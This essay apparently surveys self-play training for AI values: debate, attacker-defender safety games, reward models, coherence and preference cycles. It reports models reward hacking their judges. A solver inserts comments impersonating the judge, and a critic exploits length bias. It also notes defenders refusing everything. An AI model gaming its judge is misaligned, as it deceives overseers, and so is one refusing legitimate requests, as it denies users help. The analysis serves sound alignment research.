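The argument holds even if moral questions have right answers. Every problem in Zhou's experiment had a right answer, but the judge still rewarded mistakes because the training never used those answers. Moral truths, likewise, would not help a model whose training had no access to them.

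Having the judge answer first works only if its answer can be compared with the model's. This is possible for a simple verdict. A judge could write that a doctor must not kill one healthy person to save five patients, and then accept only answers that agree. But it would mark a model with a better moral view wrong whenever the two disagreed. In arithmetic, Zhou measured that the judge was right 93% of the time. There is no comparable figure for a judge of contested moral questions, so we can't calculate how many wrong answers it might accept.

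Many moral answers also do more than give a verdict. They weigh reasons, suggest compromises or question the choice on offer, and two good answers may differ. Gozel surveyed 27 ready-made judge set-ups and excluded three from this part of the survey because they were for subjective tasks, where committing to an answer in advance has no clear meaning. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a list of criteria instead, but has not tested this.

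The filter has a similar problem. Running a program twice is a fair test of whether its output varies, but asking a model twice about a dilemma tests only whether its answers are consistent, so a consistent prejudice would pass. If the filter kept only the dilemmas on which the model always gave the same answer, it would also remove many of the ones the model could learn the most from.

J-Zero can work without a single right answer, but it requires a way to tell which of two answers is better. The solver's answers beat the task-writer's because the solver has been trained to satisfy the judge. If the judge's values were mistaken, these pairs of answers would tend to strengthen the mistake. Breaking a question into parts might help a model with the factual side of a dilemma, such as working out who would be affected, but whether it would help the model decide how much each person's interests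 should count is less clear.

One reply is that many moral questions have agreed answers. Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to torture someone for fun, or to let a child drown to keep one's shoes dry. Developers could use such cases as the examples with known verdicts that Dash and colleagues needed, or keep them hidden as an audit like Zhou's. A judge that had started approving everything would fail the audit at once.

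This would be a useful safeguard, but it would not be a win condition. A capable model probably gets most of the agreed cases right already, so they resemble Zhou's high-accuracy settings, where the overall result was good even though the judge accepted half of the wrong answers. The rules of Go score difficult games in the same way as easy ones, but people tend to stop agreeing on moral questions when they become difficult.

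What a model learned from the agreed cases might still carry over to contested ones, much as practice on code made the Absolute Zero model better at mathematics. The researchers could confirm that improvement with mathematics tests, but for contested moral questions they would again have to rely on someone's judgement.

People can also agree and be wrong, as backgammon experts were. Many societies once widely accepted slavery. A model trained to match such a society's agreed answers would have learned to defend slavery, and its audit would have found nothing wrong.

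## Proposals for a win condition that values could use

If no rule can determine which of two moral answers is better, training needs another way to pick a winner. Researchers have had two models argue in front of a judge, had one model attack another's safeguards, rewarded judgements that fit together, and written moral principles as formulas. Another idea is to have a model learn from its own longer reflection. Some of these methods are much harder to game than others, and some produce verdicts that can't be shown to be wrong.

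### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a form of self-play for questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a model each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The game is zero-sum, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, whereas in Go the rules determine who wins.

One of their examples is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear every fact about both places, because each debater has a reason to raise whichever fact hurts the other's case most.

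The proposal depends on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and self-play should find it. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the premise holds in a given setting.

In theory, a debate can settle questions far beyond the judge's ability. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are really 168. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. At least one of those counts must be wrong, so Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. With perfect players, a judge who can only do fairly quick computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, a huge class that includes perfect play at Go with a limit on the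 number of moves.

The judge still has to get the last step right, or even perfect debaters will reach the wrong answer. For a question about prime numbers, that step is arithmetic, but a debate about whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient might come down to whether a little comfort outweighs a little deception.

The paper's one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The researchers trained a judge to recognize a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, then froze it. On its own, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, one player named the true digit, the other named a false one, and each revealed three pixels. The players were not trained and chose their pixels by searching ahead. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to work. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% alone and 85.2%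 with debate.

The players could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. Most of the successful lies involved 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. These lies probably worked because the rules excluded evidence the honest player needed. Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

### Training models to debate

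Language models were too weak for such debates in 2018, but researchers have since trained models to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points after debate training. They found no such benefit from training a single model to persuade the judge unopposed.

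*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate stops a model from learning to fool its judge. One Gemini model both solved difficult mathematics problems and criticized the solutions. A weaker, frozen Gemini model read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

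Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a worse outcome than the one Zhou found when a model judged its own arithmetic. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. The comparable figures were 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two.

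The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs, the judge favoured long answers, so the critic wrote longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is the default result of debate training without such restrictions. They also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to nitpick anyway because it was still rewarded for getting solutions rejected.

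Another of their experiments bears on the premise that lies are easier to refute than to tell. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when it was rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, add that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Developers can check this for mathematics, but on contested moral questions they would first need to know which answers were right.

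Irving and colleagues worried that debate training might go in cycles. Debaters could become honest, forget how to expose lies because nobody was telling any, and then lose to a liar. Kenton and colleagues matched solvers against critics from earlier and later in training and saw no clear cycling. This is encouraging, but the versions they matched were at most 5% of the training run apart. Matches between such close versions could miss a cycle, because in the disc game each version beats its recent predecessors even though training as a whole goes in a circle.

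### How well people judge debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges on little-known scientific and technological subjects. About half the judges started with a false belief about the subject. Every judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single model argued for one of the statements.

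Debate clearly helped, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. When several copies of the same AI judge discussed a case, a minority that was right gave in more often than a minority that was wrong. In panels of different models, a minority that was wrong gave in more often.

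Judges also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, add jargon, include logical fallacies, or plant a strong first impression. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

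The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in a typical debate. But debate training also selects for whatever sways the judge, so trained debaters might well learn to argue in these ways.

### Arguments that nobody can check

A dishonest debater can also win by breaking a false claim into steps so hard to check that its opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has come up in debate experiments.

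*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to handle arguments containing a mistake that neither player can locate. A prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover must then pick a probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither player can locate the mistake, the estimator can give many of the smaller claims low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any of them is unreasonable. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computation than the prover.

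In return, some sound arguments lose, because an honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and the researchers have since corrected the main theorem. Many moral dilemmas are hard because the considerations on each side are nearly balanced. A small change could tip the conclusion, so the protocol would probably reject even a sound argument about such a case. Its guarantees also assume that human judgement is correct on the simplest questions, where the debate ends.

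Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried the protocol on reading-comprehension questions. Their models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into debates that revealed nothing useful, and did not become more truthful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the game rewards at equilibrium and what training can find, and argue that larger models would not necessarily solve it. But they trained only models with 1 billion parameters, for at most 100 rounds, so their results are weak evidence about larger ones.

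### Debating moral questions

Irving and colleagues asked whether debate could persuade people to give up mistaken moral feelings, and suggested experiments to find out. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test so far, using AI debaters and an AI judge, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They first recorded which side each of four models consistently took on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They then described to each model a judge who was likely to disagree with it, and asked it to choose which side to defend.

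The models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to favour. The actual judge had instructions to be objective, and the models persuaded it more often when they defended the side they had originally taken. The researchers see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. On moral questions, though, a sincere debater can still be wrong. If a model finds it easier to win with the views it already has, training it to win may strengthen those views.

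The format of a debate can also change the outcome. In the sequential version of this experiment, whoever spoke second had a significant advantage. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* reports a similar problem with 1,000 everyday dilemmas. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave their verdicts at the same time and then exchanged arguments, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on only six dilemmas. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 readily conformed to verdicts it had already seen. Moving first is also an advantage in Go, but players can swap colours and use the final scores to measure the advantage. Nobody knows which speaking order gives the right verdict on a moral dilemma.

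### Attackers and defenders

Safety training offers a narrower game, in which an attacker tries to get a model to misbehave. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had one model play both sides. As the attacker, the model rewrites a request to make it harder to handle safely, and as the defender it answers the rewritten request. Separate models then classify whether the request and the answer were harmful and whether the defender refused.

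Some of the requests look suspicious but are harmless, and the attacker also gains if the defender refuses one of these. Without such requests, the defender could do well by refusing everything.

The researchers prove that if the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every possible prompt. The proof uses a simplified game in which a reward model scores each exchange from −1 to 1. The defender is rewarded for high scores and the attacker for low ones. Negative scores count as unsafe, and a plain refusal scores zero.

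1. The defender could refuse everything and score zero, so at equilibrium its average score must be at least zero.
2. Suppose some prompt would still lead to a negative score. The attacker could send that prompt every time and bring the average below zero.
3. The attacker would then gain by switching, which is impossible at equilibrium. So there is no such prompt.

But "safe" in this theorem only means that the reward model gives a score of zero or more. If the model mistakenly gives a dangerous answer 0.5, that answer counts as safe and the proof still holds. A defender that refuses everything would also satisfy the theorem. And the theorem applies only at equilibrium, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to reach exactly.

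The researchers applied the method to five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on 14 safety benchmarks. For models that had already had ordinary safety training, it reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95%. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept returning to a few themes, and the method's attacks were 17.8% more varied. Other teams have developed similar contests, including AdvGame and WaltzRL.

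Developers set the classifiers' standard for harm, and the game rewards neither player for questioning it. The defender learns to keep to that standard under attack, which is valuable if the standard is right. If a classifier labeled frank medical advice as harmful, the attacker would be rewarded for eliciting it, and the defender would learn to withhold it.

### A learned score as a ceiling

Language Self-Play applies the same kind of contest to general instructions. Kuba and colleagues had one copy of a small Llama model write hard requests for another copy to answer, and a learned reward model scored the answers. By the thousandth round, the requests included one to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a single scuba tank of air.

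The researchers compared the trained models with the original, using GPT-4o as the judge. The original model would win a third of such comparisons against itself and tie or lose the rest.

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Existing set of instructions | 40.9% |
| Self-play, pure contest | 40.1% |
| Self-play with an added quality score | 40.6% |

Self-play did about as well as training on existing instructions, so it replaced the supply of questions, but all three methods still used the same reward model as the judge. We would expect similar results if the reward model limited how far training could go, although a single comparison can't prove that it did.

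More generally, a reward model is likely to limit how much self-play can improve answers, whereas the rules of Go set no such limit. Once an answer gets the highest possible score, a better answer can't score higher. If the reward model scores the worse of two answers higher, training favours the worse one, however many new questions the model being trained generates.

To discourage tricks like answering most requests in Python, the researchers added a quality score. A frozen copy of the original model awards up to seven points for things like clarity and whether the user would like the style. Both players receive this score, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Training could then continue more or less indefinitely, though the model did not necessarily keep improving. None of the seven criteria explicitly covers whether the answer is true or the advice is ethical.

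### Coherence

Another possible referee is the consistency of a model's own judgements. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested this without self-play, using models that had learned to predict text but had no further training. Each model labelled moral statements true or false, and an algorithm searched for the set of labels with the highest score:

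score = Σᵢ log P(label i | statement i and all the other labels) − penalty for contradictions

The first part of the score is high when the model can easily predict each label from the others. The second part rules out pairs such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The algorithm starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly adds or changes one. It keeps changes that improve the score, and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck.

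The labels matched human ones well. On the Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, all four models scored at least 81%, better than chatbot versions of the same models did. On ETHICS, a benchmark covering several moral theories, the smallest Llama model improved from 65% to 86% on everyday morality and from about 58% to 80% on duty and justice, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which outcome is better. Training on a model's own labels often worked about as well as training on human ones.

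The method also reduced bias on statements about the rights of different groups. The original models were wrong 12% of the time, chatbots 10%, and the coherent labels 4%. Some of these statements say that a group has a right, and others say that it should have one. A model that rejects the first kind may be accurately describing a country where people lack that right, so not every "error" shows prejudice. All the models did better on the statements about what should be true.

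These scores measure agreement with people. The Norm Bank is presented as a record of what participants thought, and ETHICS leaves out ambiguous cases. The experiment therefore shows that models absorb a lot of conventional moral opinion from text, and that searching for coherence can bring it out. It cannot show that coherence improves on that opinion, because a model that corrected a widespread human mistake would score lower for doing so.

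Coherence also doesn't distinguish a good set of values from its opposite, because if a ranking of actions from best to worst contains no contradictions, neither does its reverse. The algorithm presumably finds the usual ranking because the model was trained on so much text that agrees with it.

Using coherence as a reward for self-play could also teach models to give the same answer every time, as happened in Pu and colleagues' coding experiments when models were rewarded for agreeing with themselves. The penalty for contradictions would make this harder with moral statements, but only where the developers had specified which statements contradict each other.

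### Moral principles as formulas

Developers can avoid a learned judge by writing a moral principle as a formula. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi did this in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where simple learning agents repeatedly played games like the prisoner's dilemma. Some agents were rewarded according to the total payoff to both players, some for equality, and some for following a rule.

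Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. The equality score below is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between the players' points to their total points.

| Outcome | Your points | Total points | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Only you cooperate | 1 | 5 | 0.4 |
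| Only you defect | 4 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Both defect | 2 | 4 | 1 |

A selfish player always does better by defecting, while a player who wants the highest total always does better by cooperating, even with someone who defects every time. A player who cares only about equality should copy the other player's move, and is just as satisfied when both defect as when both cooperate. A rule against defecting on someone who cooperated last time doesn't apply to a partner who always defects.

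Of all the proposals, a formula comes closest to the rules of Go as a way to decide who wins. It stays the same throughout training, it can't be persuaded, and developers can use it to compare any two policies, however old. Experiments can show how often agents cooperate and who ends up with what, so someone who proposes a principle can find out whether it has the intended effects. But no game can show whether total welfare matters more than equality, and developers decide that when they choose the formula.

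The formulas also need numbers. The rules of the prisoner's dilemma specify each player's points, but when someone asks a model whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, there are no given points for the parent, the children and the staff. A model would have to estimate them, and the formula would be only as reliable as those estimates.

### Amplifying a starting judgement

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) drew a different lesson from AlphaGo Zero. The program's search improves on its network's first guess at a move, and the network then learns to imitate the search. Christiano calls the first step amplification, and other researchers call the second distillation.

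He suggested doing the same with judgement. A model answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, answering each separately, and combining the results. It then learns to give the combined answer straight away, and uses its improved judgement on harder questions. If the process converges, further reflection no longer changes the model's answers.

Amplification could avoid the need for a reward that captures everything people care about. Developers would need only a way of thinking longer that improves judgement without corrupting it. Christiano thought this might be possible if the starting model was already close enough to being aligned, meaning it wanted to do what people want. Irving and colleagues later compared amplification with debate and found that they make similar assumptions about people. Debate assumes that lying is harder than arguing against a lie, while amplification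 assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie.

The comparison with AlphaGo Zero leaves out the result of the game. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random, which gives the program a signal that amplified judgement lacks. Another argued that distillation isn't automatically safe either, because a network that learns to imitate careful answers may also learn something else.

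Suppose a model gives no weight to the suffering of farm animals when deciding whether to recommend a new farming method. Longer reflection might correct its estimate of how many animals the method would harm from 100 to 100,000, but the recommendation would stay the same because the model would still give their suffering no weight. Reflection might eventually reveal an inconsistency if the model gives weight to the suffering of dogs but not pigs. The model could make its views consistent by giving pigs more weight or dogs less, and the choice would depend on the judgement it started with.

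## Whether comparisons of values are transitive

A search for coherent values assumes that a consistent ranking exists. A reward model does too, because it gives each option a single score, and single scores can't represent circular preferences.

People arguing about whether values are transitive often mix up four possibilities. One person might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A majority might have circular preferences like these even if no individual does. A language model might give circular verdicts when it acts as a judge. And goodness itself might be circular, so that A really is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, whatever anyone prefers.

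### One person's preferences

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people's choices between gambles are circular. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober later repeated his experiment with the prizes adjusted for inflation.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $28.00 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $26.60 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $25.20 |
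| d | 10 in 24 | $23.80 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $22.40 |

Neighbouring gambles have similar odds, so some people ignore the odds and pick the bigger prize. They choose a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e. But the odds of a and e differ too much to ignore, so they choose e over a.

Tversky gave 18 students a short test and kept the eight who seemed prone to choosing this way. Each of them then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Tversky counted a student as preferring the gamble they chose more than half the time, and concluded that five of the eight had intransitive preferences.

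Regenwetter and colleagues object that a person can produce this pattern by changing their mind. They give the example of an academic who always meets a student at the nearest of three places. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Over a term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, although she follows a consistent ranking every day.

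They therefore use a stricter test. If a person has some transitive ranking on each occasion, however often it changes, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

On any one occasion, someone who ranks A over B and B over C must also rank A over C, so the sum for that occasion can't be more than 1, and neither can the average across occasions. The academic scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the maximum. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 30% of the time would score 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.5, which no mixture of rankings can explain.

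Only one of Tversky's eight students broke this limit by a statistically significant amount. In the repeat experiment, 18 unscreened students made choices from three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 sets of results, both from the same student, broke the limit significantly, and chance alone could easily produce that many.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Violations of transitive preference*, using Tversky's data and data from four later experiments, with 116 participants in all. They fitted models in which a person weighs the difference in odds against the difference in prizes. For 35% of participants, they found strong support for a model in which the majority choices go in a circle. Some of these people could still have been changing their minds, as the academic did. For 23%, the supported model broke even the stricter limit.

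The two teams disagree partly because they asked different questions. Regenwetter and colleagues asked whether transitive preferences could have produced the data, while Ranyard and colleagues asked whether an intransitive model explained the data better. With 20 choices per pair, the answer to both can be yes. Some people probably have circular preferences, but they are a minority even when the gambles are designed to elicit such preferences.

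Moral choices may be less prone to intransitivity. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports a test of 28 people in which everyone's choices were consistent with transitive but uncertain preferences. A model in which each person had one fixed ranking and rarely departed from it did poorly.

Carelessness also causes some inconsistency. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, 8% of the sets of three comparisons that people made between motives were intransitive, but so were 2.6% of those they made between ages, heights and weights, where a correct order certainly exists.

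A developer who trains a reward model on one person's moral choices will therefore probably find few truly circular preferences. The person's averaged choices may still be circular if their ranking changes from day to day.

### A majority's preferences

The same thing can happen when each ranking belongs to a different person. Suppose three people are deciding how a model should answer a dying patient's questions, and each ranks three principles.

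| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Honesty | Kindness | Autonomy |
| Tom | Kindness | Autonomy | Honesty |
| Ravi | Autonomy | Honesty | Kindness |

Maria and Ravi put honesty above kindness. Maria and Tom put kindness above autonomy. Tom and Ravi put autonomy above honesty. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it.

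A standard reward model trained on these comparisons would give all three principles the same score, because each wins three of its six comparisons. It would then predict that people split evenly on every pair, when they actually split two to one.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, some reward model gives the majority's choice the higher score in every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. This result covers only which option scores higher, not by how much.

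- If there is a cycle, each answer in it would need a higher score than the next, and the last a higher score than the first. No set of numbers can do this.
- If there is no cycle, some answer beats all the others. Give it the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

Looking for cycles of three is enough, because a longer cycle contains one. For example, A might beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

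The Bradley–Terry model, which developers normally use, requires more than the absence of cycles because it also predicts the size of each majority. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, it predicts that 69% prefer A to C. If only 55% do, there is still no cycle, but the model's prediction is wrong.

### How likely a majority cycle is

Three answers can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues simulated random ways of dividing a population among these rankings and found that about 6% produce a cycle.

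They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. Their proof assumes a Luce model, in which every answer has a positive weight. Each labeller picks a favourite with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks the next from those remaining, and so on. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, for example, a labeller produces the ranking 1-2-3 with probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. If there are n answers, at least three labellers, and weights that stay within fixed limits, then

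P(at least one Condorcet cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on n.

The case of three labellers with equal weights shows why. Any three answers form a cycle with probability 1/18, since 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, as Maria, Tom and Ravi's do. We can divide 300 answers into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that none of these groups forms a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%.

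This is less damaging to reward models than it sounds. A single cycle is enough for the theorem, but in this example, on average, 17 out of 18 groups of three are transitive.

The Luce model also implies that the chance of a labeller preferring one answer to another is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If the weights all differ, a large enough population would have no cycles, and a reward model could represent its preferences perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a limited number of people. If two thirds of the population prefer one answer, a panel of three will still vote against it 26% of the time, while a panel of 101 will do so less than 0.1% of the time. Larger panels would remove most of these cycles, except among answers that are nearly tied.

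But the assumption leaves out a more persistent source of cycles. In a Luce model, all labellers draw their rankings from the same distribution, whereas Maria, Tom and Ravi might each represent a third of the population, in which case asking more people would confirm the cycle.

Majority preferences cannot form a cycle under some kinds of disagreement. Suppose people are choosing whether a model should be strict, moderate or lenient about giving medical advice. Each person has a favourite point on this scale and likes options less the further they are from it, so nobody ranks "moderate" last. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If a majority prefers strict to moderate, everyone in that majority puts lenient last, so the majority ranking is strict, moderate, lenient. If a majority prefers lenient to moderate, the ranking is reversed. If neither happens, moderate beats both other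 options, so there is no cycle in any of the three cases.

Questions about how much of something to allow may often be like this, but questions about which principle matters most need not be. Honesty, kindness and autonomy have no natural middle, and in the example above each comes last for somebody.

Cycles seem to be very rare in politics. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025) reports no robust evidence of a majority cycle in any of 253 electoral polls from 59 countries. This is strong evidence against modeling public opinion as random rankings. But an election has few parties, which voters often place on a line from left to right, while a language model can write any number of answers to a moral question.

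The most direct evidence on values comes from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), which asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when answering contentious questions, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one of these values to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. The resulting network linked 85 values through 100 majority judgements that one value was wiser than another in some context, and it contained only one small cycle.

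This is encouraging, but 85 values make 3,570 pairs, so a network with 100 links had few chances to contain a cycle. The stories also presented each change as a plausible gain in wisdom, which may have made participants more likely to agree with its direction. The researchers say transitivity needs more testing. They expect cycles where people are fighting over power and no balancing value exists, and their method cannot resolve such cycles.

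### A model's verdicts

Most self-play on language uses a model as the judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two OpenAI models gave circular verdicts on which answer followed an instruction better. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) gives comparable figures for long answers to questions. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would give circular verdicts 25% of the time.

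| Judge | Task | Circular verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Following instructions | 4–8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Following instructions | 21–23% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was therefore not much more consistent than chance. It often reacted to the order of the answers, and swapping them affected at least one of the three comparisons for over 96% of the instructions. Models that judge values have the same weakness. *EigenBench* (2025), which uses models to compare how well answers fit a set of values, found that Claude 3 Haiku significantly favoured the second answer and GPT-4.1 Nano the first.

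Removing verdicts that depend on the order of the options removes most cycles. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), at most 1.7% of the remaining sets of three were circular. But the samples were small, and the filter probably also removes the closest comparisons, where a real cycle would be most likely.

GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles even when its verdicts did not depend on order, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it was applying different criteria to different pairs. A checklist reduced cycles slightly. Step-by-step reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order but led it to produce more cycles, so the usual advice to let a judge think first may not help here.

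GPT-4-Turbo gave circular verdicts about twice as often when the three models it was comparing were similar in strength (8.45%) as when they were far apart (3.98%). Self-play usually compares answers from a model and a near copy of it, so the answers are very similar. A judge's overall error rate may therefore understate how often it would be inconsistent during training.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models once they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions and both orders. The margins still did not fit a single scale, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever model the researchers used as the common opponent. A developer who trained a model to beat one fixed opponent could therefore misjudge its progress against the others.

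### Noise and conflicting criteria

Researchers disagree about why a model's preferences form cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats the cycles as random measurement error when the judge is applying a single criterion. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains them as the result of mixing several rankings, each of which is consistent.

The difference matters for training because a developer can usually remove a cycle that is noise by collecting more verdicts on each pair. More verdicts will only make the cycle clearer if it comes from conflicting criteria.

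*TAME* (2026) shows how conflicting criteria can trap a system that keeps revising itself. Three versions of the system have these scores in three categories.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Category 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Category 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The categories play the same role as Maria, Tom and Ravi. B beats A in two categories, C beats B in two, and A beats C in two. If the system accepts any change that improves most categories, it can go from A to B to C and back to A forever, even though every measurement is exact.

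The system can avoid the loop by accepting a change only if it raises the average score, since a number that always rises can't return to an earlier value. All three versions average 0.6, so the system would stay with A. But the average treats the three categories as equally important, which would be a moral judgement if they were honesty, kindness and autonomy.

Such conflicts are easy to find. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures of language models, such as accuracy, speed and length of output, as voters, and finds a cycle in 51 of the 57 subject areas tested. One cycle among any three measures was enough for a subject area to count, so the figure doesn't show that most comparisons are circular.

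Self-play can go in a circle even when the judge's preferences are transitive. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) discusses a paradox about random quantities, in which A is more likely than not to exceed B, B to exceed C, and C to exceed A. The same can happen with three models that each write answers at three equally likely levels of quality, even if the judge always picks the better answer.

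| Model | Quality of its answers |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 or 9 |
| B | 1, 6 or 8 |
| C | 3, 5 or 7 |

If the judge always picks the better answer, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five cases out of nine. Training a model to win more than half its comparisons could therefore cycle through the three endlessly. Training it to raise its average quality would avoid this, because all three average 5, but it requires a score for quality and not just a verdict on which answer is better.

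### Whether goodness itself could be circular

So far, cycles have come from people or models disagreeing, wavering or making mistakes. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that "better than" may not be transitive even for someone who makes no mistakes. Their main arguments use a spectrum of cases.

1. Start with a year of agony. Compare it with pain that is very slightly milder but lasts ten times as long. The longer pain seems worse.
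2. Make the pain slightly milder again and ten times longer again. This also seems worse than the step before.
3. Continue until the pain is only a mild headache that lasts for an unimaginable length of time.
4. If "worse than" is transitive, the headache must be worse than the year of agony. Most people think it is not.

Either at least one of these judgements is wrong, or comparisons of values are not transitive. Temkin and Rachels think we should take the second possibility seriously.

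*Intransitive Ethics* follows them and argues that any minimally plausible ethical theory generates intransitive preferences. Even act utilitarianism, the view that we should always do whatever produces the most good, avoids this only in the version the article considers least plausible. The article also answers the objection that these spectrum arguments are merely sorites arguments, like the one that removes grains from a heap until it is absurd to call it a heap. One difference is that each step of the spectrum seems to make things clearly worse, whereas removing a single grain never seems to matter.

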